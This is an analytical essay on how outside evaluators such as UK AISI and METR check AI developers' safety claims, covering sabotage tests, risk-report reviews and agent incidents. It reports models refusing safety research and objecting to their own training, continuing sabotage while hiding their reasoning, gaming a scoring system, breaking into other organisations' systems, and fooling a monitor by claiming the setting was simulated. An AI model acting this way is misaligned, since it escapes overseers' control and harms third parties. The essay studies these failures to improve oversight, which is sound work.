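The institute's April 2026 case study covered a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models. It found no confirmed sabotage, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. They objected, for example, to being involved in their own training. Anthropic's own tests had found Opus 4.5 to be broadly well aligned, with low rates of undesirable behaviour. The two findings are compatible, but a company that planned to use the model for safety research would want to know about the refusals, and it would not learn of them from the description "well aligned".

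UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round with 297 scenarios, each of which gave the model a research job inside an AI company. The institute tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, as well as two older models. The two new models almost never refused, and none of the four started any sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but human reviewers concluded that the judge was wrong.

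The institute then gave each model a record of work in which an earlier model had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued after a record that included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match what it told the user, which a tester who could read only the final answers would have missed. The rate was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

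All the models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked. The absence of spontaneous sabotage is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though their answers don't prove that the models noticed without being asked, or that they behaved better because they noticed.

Hiring more outsiders doesn't solve this problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it will behave well for the developer, the institute and any third tester, so their reports will agree and share the same error. The testers would have to make the tests harder to recognise or look at what the model does in real use. The company can study how the model behaves in its own work, which the institute could only simulate.

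METR draws a similar conclusion from GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models seem better behaved, METR may become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says checking for this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which normal pre-release testing doesn't provide.

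### Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

Before releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic had to judge how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR also evaluated the model before release to answer much the same question, so this case is closer than the others to an external second report.

METR (2026) asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Its evidence included tests on five tasks, among them a constrained version of a popular AI research contest and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic wrote in its system card that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and that external testing was consistent with this.

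A reader can't tell from the word "consistent" alone whether METR reached Anthropic's conclusion or just found nothing that contradicted it. Anthropic had used much the same wording about METR's tests of an earlier model, Mythos 5. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted that summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

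About six weeks later, METR published a separate study, for which it had much more access. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this included data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in its system card for another model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models.

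The study may not contradict what Anthropic said in September. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, which is below 2. The same calculation gives 2.4 at the top of METR's interval. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). So people can roughly agree on the speed of research and still disagree about whether it crosses the threshold.

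According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model gave a far higher number, saying in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

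The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details could help others speed up their AI development too.

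### Finding the cause of a gap

| Model and test | Developer's figure | Outsider's figure | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Model version and computing budget, probably also the problems |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, public games | 38.3% | 13.3% with the official harness | Harness |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9%, run by ARC Prize with OpenAI's memory features | 62.7% | Mainly the harness |
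| GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% time horizon | – | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | How METR scored cheating |
| Anthropic's rate of progress | 1.7 times the earlier rate | 1.9 times | METR included unreleased models |

When two test results differ, the cause is easiest to find if only one thing changed between the tests. ARC Prize could measure the effect of the harness because it ran the same model on the same games at the same settings. The published o3 scores don't allow such a comparison.

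A company with two conflicting reports could do the same on a small scale. The test team and the contractor would choose perhaps 20 tasks where their results differed, and the contractor would rerun them with the team's harness but keep its own budget and scoring rule. If the gap closed, the harness was the cause. If not, they would try the team's budget next, and then its scoring rule. They would have to run each task several times, because a model's answers vary. They might find that two causes work together, for example if a bigger budget helps only when the harness gives the model access to its earlier work.

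### Why agreement can mean little

Two testers who use the same tasks can miss the same faults. Their reports may then agree, which leaves no discrepancy to investigate, and people may wrongly take the agreement as proof that both are right. Suppose the tasks can't reveal 15% of serious faults, and each tester independently misses 6% of the rest. One tester then misses about 20% of all serious faults, and two testers together still miss about 15%. If they had used different tasks and their misses were fully independent, together they would have missed only about 4%.

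Epoch AI's June 2026 update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Two testers who scored a model on the old problems could have agreed closely despite these errors, because both would have marked its answers against the same wrong solutions.

The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 for Anthropic's progress have a similar weakness. Both use Anthropic's index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes later tests that suggest why. In November 2026, METR tried models on tasks that require judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Repeating the calculation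 with the same index would not have revealed these weaknesses.

Agreement between two assessments is more convincing when their tests differ. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, compares two assessments of that model's hacking ability. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was about as good as its Mythos model at identifying vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them. UK AISI judged Opus 5 broadly similar to Mythos 5 but modestly worse. Both put Opus 5 behind, though by different amounts, and a flaw in Anthropic's exploit test is unlikely to have misled UK AISI in the same way.

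## Internal and external reviews of AI developers' risk reports

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR mostly examines the methodology and runs few new tests. A team inside Anthropic has reviewed some of the same reports. The practice began with a trial run in 2025.

### The pilot report and its two reviews

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to writing a full argument about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) once its models passed a certain level of ability. None had passed it by the summer of 2025, but Anthropic wrote such an argument anyway to see what problems would come up. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage to be very low but not fully negligible. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a misaligned model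 takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

The pilot dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of work on its own, and that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks. Anthropic also claimed that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. The report team didn't think these general claims were enough by themselves, so it also examined nine specific ways that sabotage might lead to catastrophe.

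Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR wrote the external one. Both sets of reviewers saw evidence that was not in the report. Both endorsed the report's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not accept every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but published without waiting for consensus.

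In their announcement, Bowman and colleagues say that the two reviews led them to substantially revise their account of the threats, and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. They don't say whether the internal team answers to the people whose work it reviewed.

However, the pilot was an easy test of this arrangement. Customers were already using Opus 4, the framework did not yet require a report, and the authors put thoroughness ahead of speed. No launch depended on the reviewers' verdict, so the pilot shows that the procedure can work when the company has little to lose by accepting criticism.

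### What METR asked for

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent a small METR team a draft of the report, including the passages it planned to remove from the public version. The two sides then talked in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also provided sample data from its earlier alignment tests and the internal evidence behind its conclusion that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the framework's thresholds for autonomy. It also let METR speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

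METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions that it expected its analysis to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability covered by the framework's thresholds. Another was that METR knew about every feature that could make the model substantially more capable. METR also wanted confirmation that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and that Anthropic had monitoring in place that should have caught this.

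The longest item on METR's list of assumptions concerned the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working through a problem. METR needed to know whether these notes reliably showed what the model was doing. It asked, for instance, whether Anthropic had ever penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.

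METR looked for ways to check Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It asked Anthropic to show the completed checklist to its employees, who might notice mistakes. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published its review, it had managed to interview only one employee, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's.

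One interview can't reveal much. Suppose one in ten of the employees with relevant knowledge would have known that a particular answer was wrong. An interview with one of them, chosen at random, would have had a 10% chance of exposing the mistake, and ten interviews about a 65% chance.

METR then asked for more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked that its monitoring software was accurate
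- a deceptive persona that staff had noticed in early versions of the model, and what they had done about it
- how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, after allowing for better training methods
- how far training might have distorted the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work it relied on

Anthropic supplied evidence on the first two. On whistleblowing, it said it had received no reports of sabotage-related failures to follow its framework. METR could not directly verify the computing figures.

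Anthropic used those figures to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and METR relied on this when it judged what Opus 4 could do. Anthropic kept the figures out of the public report, which METR considered reasonable because competitors could have used them. On this point, the public therefore has to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic.

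### The answer that Anthropic corrected

The question about written reasoning produced the clearest benefit of the exercise. Companies read a model's reasoning partly to catch bad intentions. If training rewards the model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write harmless reasoning while behaving as badly as before. Anthropic indicated in its checklist answers that its training had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model.

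METR asked for details. Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published information about how it had dealt with this pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models.

The correction also strengthened one of METR's most serious remaining objections, which was that the model might have learned to keep quiet about bad motives. METR considered this more plausible because of the training pressure. If METR had accepted the first answer, the report would have contained a mistake about one of the main methods of catching a misaligned model.

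However, it was Anthropic that found the evidence, by searching its own records after METR asked a good question, and it reported the unwelcome answer. Its first answer was presumably an honest mistake, since a company trying to mislead METR could have repeated it. The process worked because Anthropic cooperated, and it would offer much less protection against a developer that wanted to game it. A dishonest developer would need to keep its false answers consistent with the documents it shared and with what its employees said in interviews, but a single interview would add little difficulty.

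### METR's objections to the pilot

METR sorted its objections by how much they mattered to the report's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue made one of the supporting claims meaningfully less certain, but METR didn't think it affected the conclusion. A critical issue was likely to affect the conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, the published version has 9 minor and 3 significant, and neither had any critical issues.

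The total number of issues fell from 23 to 12, but some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues must have gone. Anthropic also dealt with some problems that METR raised in conversation. The counts show that Anthropic took the review seriously, but they don't measure how much safer anything became, because a company can resolve many objections to a report by rewriting it.

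Two of the three significant issues concerned what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4 had deceptive motives, it would need a strategy for hiding them, and that it wasn't capable enough to work one out without written reasoning. METR replied that the model might not need a strategy, because it could have learned in training not to mention certain goals, much as a person picks up a habit. It might also have learned to recognise tests in the same way, so its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests was weaker evidence than the report suggested.

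The third was about Anthropic's estimates of how hard sabotage would be. In several cases, Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that a harmful action would be too complex for Opus 4. METR pointed out that the difficulty probably depends on Anthropic's precautions, and that without them current models might be capable of some kinds of sabotage.

Among the minor issues, METR questioned trials in which auditors had found the hidden fault in a deliberately misaligned model. METR thought the planted faults were so broad and easy to trigger that the auditors' success was unsurprising. Software researchers had made the same objection to planted faults decades earlier. METR also thought Opus 4 might reliably do hour-long programming tasks if someone spent enough money on elicitation, for instance by running it 1,000 times and taking the most common answer.

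Another dispute shows how hard it can be to interpret evidence about a model that may be hiding something. While training Opus 4, Anthropic had discouraged reward hacking whenever it caught it. This might have taught the model either to stop cheating or to hide it better. Anthropic noted that cheating in the model's code and mentions of cheating in its reasoning had declined at the same rate, and argued that the mentions should have declined faster if the model had been learning to hide its cheating. METR didn't find this convincing, because nobody really knows what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide something.

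Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low. It relied partly on Anthropic's argument and partly on its own experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. This is sensible, but it helps explain why METR found no critical issues. A reviewer who already has good reason to think a model is too weak to do much harm will rarely find a gap in the argument that changes the conclusion. The same gaps would matter more in a report on a more capable model.

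### How separate the two reviews were

The internal and external reviews of the pilot reached the same conclusion, but they were not independent. Shortly after METR started work, Anthropic gave it a draft of the internal review. A few METR employees had already commented informally, as individuals, on earlier drafts of the risk report.

Reading the internal review probably helped METR by showing it which concerns of Anthropic's own experts to follow up. But if METR and the internal team raised the same objection, nobody could tell whether METR had found it independently or read it in the review. For the same reason, the overlap between their lists can't be used to estimate how many faults both missed. METR could have avoided this problem by recording its own objections before it opened the internal review, which would have added perhaps a week or two.

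METR also let Anthropic influence which checks it ran. It considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on its own collection of examples of model misbehaviour, but decided not to after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples didn't closely match the behaviour the software was meant to detect. That is a good reason, but it came partly from the people under review. METR's *Updates* for March 2026 describe a direct attack on some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, a three-week exercise in which a METR employee found several new vulnerabilities.

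Anthropic repeatedly revised the report in response to METR's comments, so when METR reviewed the final version, it was partly assessing its own suggestions. This is a good way to improve a report, which was probably the right priority for a pilot. But a chief executive who reads only the final review learns less about how good the test team's original work was.

### Reviewing the method as well as the report

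METR was also one of the outsiders who commented on OpenAI's retraining experiments with gpt-oss. It published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up five days before publishing its review of Anthropic's pilot.

Because OpenAI had published its own record too, readers can compare the two and check whether the company described a declined recommendation fairly.

Reviewers who comment during an experiment can change how the developer runs it, as OpenAI's reviewers did. METR saw Anthropic's evidence only after the company had collected most of it, so METR could ask for more explanation or suggest tests for next time. Several of its recommendations were for next time. It advised Anthropic to keep better records of incidents, because finding no concerning incidents means little if nobody was recording them. It also suggested predicting how well new models would perform before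 testing them, so that surprises would be easier to notice.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 11 February 2026. METR reviewed it, then reviewed a revised version that Anthropic shared on 3 March, and published both reviews on 12 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the revised version. Readers could compare METR's opinion before and after the changes, whereas with the pilot they had seen only METR's final review and a count of the earlier objections.

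METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible, though METR had two major disagreements with the argument. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them as tests. The tests had also missed some low-severity misbehaviour that was found elsewhere, which suggested to METR that there might be more.

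METR's other main complaint was that Anthropic had provided very little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch a worrying new ability. Staff can report only what they have noticed, and they may not have tried to get the model's best performance. Anthropic also hadn't used strong elicitation methods, such as extra training, when it tested how well the model could conceal its reasoning.

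METR changed its opinion of only one of Anthropic's four general claims after the revisions.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view, 11 February version | METR's view, 3 March version |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by current methods are relatively unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| The alignment tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
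| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult for Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |

METR had objected to the first claim because Anthropic mostly considered one stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Dangerous goals could plausibly come from other stages too. METR dropped this objection in its second review, presumably because Anthropic had revised the passage.

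The remaining uncertainty about the third claim weakens the second. If the model might be able to hide dangerous goals from the tests, finding none is only weak evidence that it has none. To fix this, Anthropic needed to run new experiments, which take longer than editing the report. Both of METR's major disagreements remained after the revision.

METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer reporting before the launch would not have had this evidence, so METR's conclusion is not a good guide to what it would have told a chief executive still deciding whether to release the model.

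### What Anthropic told METR in private

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about the Opus 4.6 report, and some of the answers changed METR's opinion. For example, Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning tasks for any that might encourage a model to seek power. METR at first rated the lack of information about these scans as a significant issue, but reduced it to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results, including that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand and found that they didn't look more worrying than the others.

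Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another answer, it told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the results suggested. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Reviewers should treat errors this way, because a mistake that makes a model look too dangerous is still evidence about how carefully the company runs its tests.

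Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR wanted more analysis of why. METR dropped this objection entirely after Anthropic privately told it something about the cause. The public report did not include the explanation, so outsiders can see that METR changed its mind but can't judge whether it should have. METR did mark each objection that it dropped or downgraded for such reasons, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement.

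METR also pointed out an assumption that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic had argued that its conclusions would apply to similar models in the near future if certain conditions held. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give a misaligned model more opportunities for sabotage than it would have at Anthropic. This kind of gap is hard to find by rechecking test results, because accurate tests may not cover the situation.

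### When the report did not support its conclusion

METR was more critical of a broader risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In its section on AI that automates research and development, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

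Criticism that a report's conclusion is badly supported matters even if the conclusion is true, because Anthropic publishes these reports partly so that others can see why it considers its models safe enough. If the argument fails, people have to rely on their general impression of the model. That becomes less comfortable as models improve, because the impression comes mainly from older and weaker ones.

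METR again published an original review and an updated one. METR (2026) said it would publish a further update if changes in the final public report materially affected its opinions. It also recommended that people read the original review, because that version described the report as METR had first received it.

This is a good rule for second reports in general. A revised review shows whether the company can repair its argument once someone has pointed out the faults, while the original shows what the company would have relied on otherwise. If first versions keep containing the same kind of fault, a pattern that final versions would hide, the chief executive has a reason to change how the test team works.

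For this review, METR also used non-public information from an earlier one. Repeated reviews give an evaluator background knowledge that a new contractor would lack. They also make the evaluator harder to replace and more used to the company's way of thinking.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The company raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade article. One reason was that models had misled people or tried to get around restrictions in controlled tests.

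Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes some of METR's earlier concerns in its list of limitations, acknowledging that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. METR may have influenced this, but Anthropic's own test results could have led it to the same view. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

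The report also includes a review of the misalignment section by Claude, Anthropic's own AI. An AI reviewer is inexpensive and can read the whole report, including the appendices, so it may well catch inconsistencies that people overlook. But it is a poor check on whether Claude models are misaligned, since a misaligned model might not answer that question honestly. It would also probably share blind spots with the models the report describes.

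Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help choose the company's board, had the power to request an outside review of the report, but thezvi noted that it had not done so. A request from the trust would have set a useful precedent, because the outside reviewer would have worked for someone other than the managers responsible for the report. thezvi also thought it odd that Anthropic left hacking out of its core threats. A reviewer who goes through the report section by section can easily miss an omission like this.

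METR reviewed two sections of the report, with very different access for each. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on 20 October and relied solely on the internal version of the report. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

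Reviewers who see only the report can find contradictions and missing steps, but not a mistake like the one about training pressure in the pilot, which was discovered because METR asked a question and Anthropic checked its records. METR's October review is therefore weaker evidence than the pilot review, even though it covered much more capable models.

### A disagreement about a threshold

METR had far more information for its second review, which came out on 5 November and covered the section on automated research. The review was part of the study of Anthropic's rate of progress, which took 11 weeks according to The Indian Express. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning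 threshold by then.

This is the most important disagreement in the series so far. A threshold is supposed to trigger action before the danger becomes serious, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. METR's earlier criticisms were mostly about how well Anthropic argued for conclusions that METR shared, but this one was about a fact that affects what the company's own policy requires.

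*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions of the August report, which help explain the dispute. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up above two was plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

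Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its central estimate, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. But the public version left out this uncertainty, so a chief executive who read only a summary like that could conclude that the company had clearly stayed below the threshold. Auditors in Gujarat also reported many readings just under the legal limit, but a single estimate can't show a pattern, and nothing suggests Anthropic invented its figure.

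METR could have noticed this problem without spending 11 weeks inside the company. The figures were in the private report, so a deputy could also have found it with simple arithmetic. A company could prevent it by requiring every summary to give an estimate's range whenever that range includes a threshold.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its framework. If Anthropic accepts that it had crossed the threshold by July, METR's review will have corrected an error in the company's August report, though nearly twelve weeks after that report came out.

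### Who controls the published review

Anthropic has had some control over what METR publishes in several of these reviews, but the terms have varied. During the pilot, METR was under a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could check the review before publication. Both sides informally understood that the check was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes.

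Anthropic could redact any part of the October 2026 review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that they made minor changes after hearing from it but changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto can have an effect, since reviewers who hope to publish may soften their wording from the start. A veto also makes the published record harder to interpret, because outsiders might never learn of a very critical review that a company vetoed, and the published reviews would then be more favorable to the company than the full set.

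The November terms were better in one respect. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers still can't check that material, but they can tell which conclusions depend on it.

An outside reviewer can also judge whether the company is hiding too much. For the pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were valid, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of their disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing evidence about the model's abilities, which Anthropic did.

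METR was slightly more critical of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. It thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. Anthropic had justified another as protecting public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. METR assessed only the redactions, not whether the report should have included other things Anthropic had told it privately.

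## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it relied mostly on what the company wrote or told it. In 2026 outside evaluators also began to work inside AI companies, where they could look for evidence themselves. This gave them more access, but the company still decided who could come in, how long they could stay and which of its staff they could question.

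METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in early pilots, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks people not to say that it audited them. METR worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect decisions about deploying the models.

### One assessment of four companies

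A test just before release can't cover what a model does earlier, while only the company's staff are using it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, tried to address this by assessing the AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. It also gave METR non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but had no right to approve it. Some of METR's earlier agreements had given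 companies that right.

A company could therefore hide facts but not change conclusions, although hiding the evidence for a conclusion makes that conclusion less convincing. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without any mention.

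The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved non-public facts for publication. This could bias the published results. Suppose 20 of 100 assessed companies have a serious problem. If half of those 20 withdraw after reading their private reports and every other company stays, the published results will cover 90 companies, 10 of which have a serious problem, and the rate will appear to be 11% instead of 20%.

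If a company had silently withdrawn from the pilot, the picture of the industry would have been distorted, even though nothing METR wrote about the other four companies would have become false. The threat of withdrawal may have mattered more, because it could lead METR to soften what it wrote even if no company withdrew. METR says that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is good practice, but METR was judging relevance while also needing the company to stay in the pilot.

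However, some companies might have refused to take part if they couldn't withdraw easily. METR could still let companies withdraw but name the participants at the start, so that no company could withdraw secretly. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible.

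OpenAI investigated and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also let three people from AI safety organisations examine how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

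OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. Wijk and colleagues explain that it invited the team back twice because limited data had weakened earlier versions of their report. This is to OpenAI's credit, but a short visit could easily have led to a report based on inadequate data.

OpenAI also defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission that week. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Wijk and colleagues give their scope as 26 June to 13 July, so they apparently weren't confined to OpenAI's dates.

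The outside evaluators changed the account of what the agents were trying to do. The Decoder had reported that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. A company that knew only the first account might protect the answers better but leave the scoring system unchanged.

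The three investigators couldn't read all the evidence in six days. Even if they had divided up the messages and read nothing else for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per message, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Greenblatt, complaining that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the complaint is Greenblatt's own.

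OpenAI published its own report the same week. The company says the outsiders' assessment informed its analysis, so the two reports are not independent.

### The incident that Anthropic's scan missed

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic looked for similar incidents involving its own models. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

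In August, Anthropic discovered that the scan had left out some transcripts of tests that also had internet access (Anthropic, 2026). The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed the gap because it had to assemble records for METR, which hadn't yet found anything itself. An outside check can therefore help before the outsider starts work, provided that the company must hand over the underlying records and not just its conclusions.

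Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

That is reassuring, but four incidents is a small sample. If the method missed 30% of such incidents, it would still have a 24% chance of finding all four. Claude, as the reviewer, might also be misled by a model's arguments during a search. When Anthropic tried out new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning, the software would have missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and this misled the monitor.

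Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, and without needing an outsider, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic blamed its first explanation partly on the rush to disclose.

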